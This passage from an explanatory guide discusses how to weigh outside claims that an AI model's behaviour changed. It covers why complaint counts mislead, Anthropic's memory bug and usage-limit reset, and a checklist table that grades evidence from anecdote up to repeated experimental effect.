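Without a series of test results, people often count complaints. The number of complaints depends on what users expect and pay, as well as on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. It also reported a change for about 2% of new sign-ups, which Anthropic called a test, and a move to consumption-based pricing for enterprise customers. One analyst thought the new pricing could triple heavy users' costs.

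A customer who faces a higher bill may complain about an error they would previously have ignored. News coverage prompts others to report old problems, and customers who cancel stop reporting them. Complaints can therefore rise or fall while the model stays the same. In this case the causes of complaints may overlap, because Anthropic believes the memory-clearing bug also used up customers' usage limits faster.

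Recovery is especially hard to judge from complaints. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23, three days after the last fix. If complaints fell afterward, part of the drop could have come from the reset or from regression to the mean after an unusually bad month.

### A checklist for outside claims

The engineer can grade a claim by going through these checks in order and stopping at the first "no". For a side-by-side test on the same tasks, the engineer may skip the second and third checks, because the test needs no record over time.

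A claim with a low grade may still be true, because the grade rates only the evidence. OpenAI was right to withdraw its update without waiting for an experiment, since delay would have harmed users and the earlier version was available. The grade matters more for identifying which change caused the problem, or for predicting that the same change will do harm again.

| Check | Grade if the answer is no | Example of that grade |
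|---|---|---|
| Did a documented change reach the affected users before the behavior changed? | Anecdote | A user's feeling that a model was better last month |
| Did somebody measure the same behavior, on comparable tasks, repeatedly before and after? | Dated coincidence | The GPT-4o update, on the published evidence; the Claude Code audit |
| Did the behavior recover when only that change was reversed, or did an unaffected series stay level? | Before-and-after record | The refund instruction, with one change and no withdrawal |
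| Did the investigator set the timing in advance, or run both versions side by side? | Natural experiment | A daily probe set that recovered when Anthropic fixed the memory bug, if anyone had run one |
| Did the effect recur, in three demonstrations on one model or in a second side-by-side test on new tasks? | Single experimental result | Anthropic's removal of the brevity instruction |
| All of the above | Repeated experimental effect | The help-page study, with its three phase changes |
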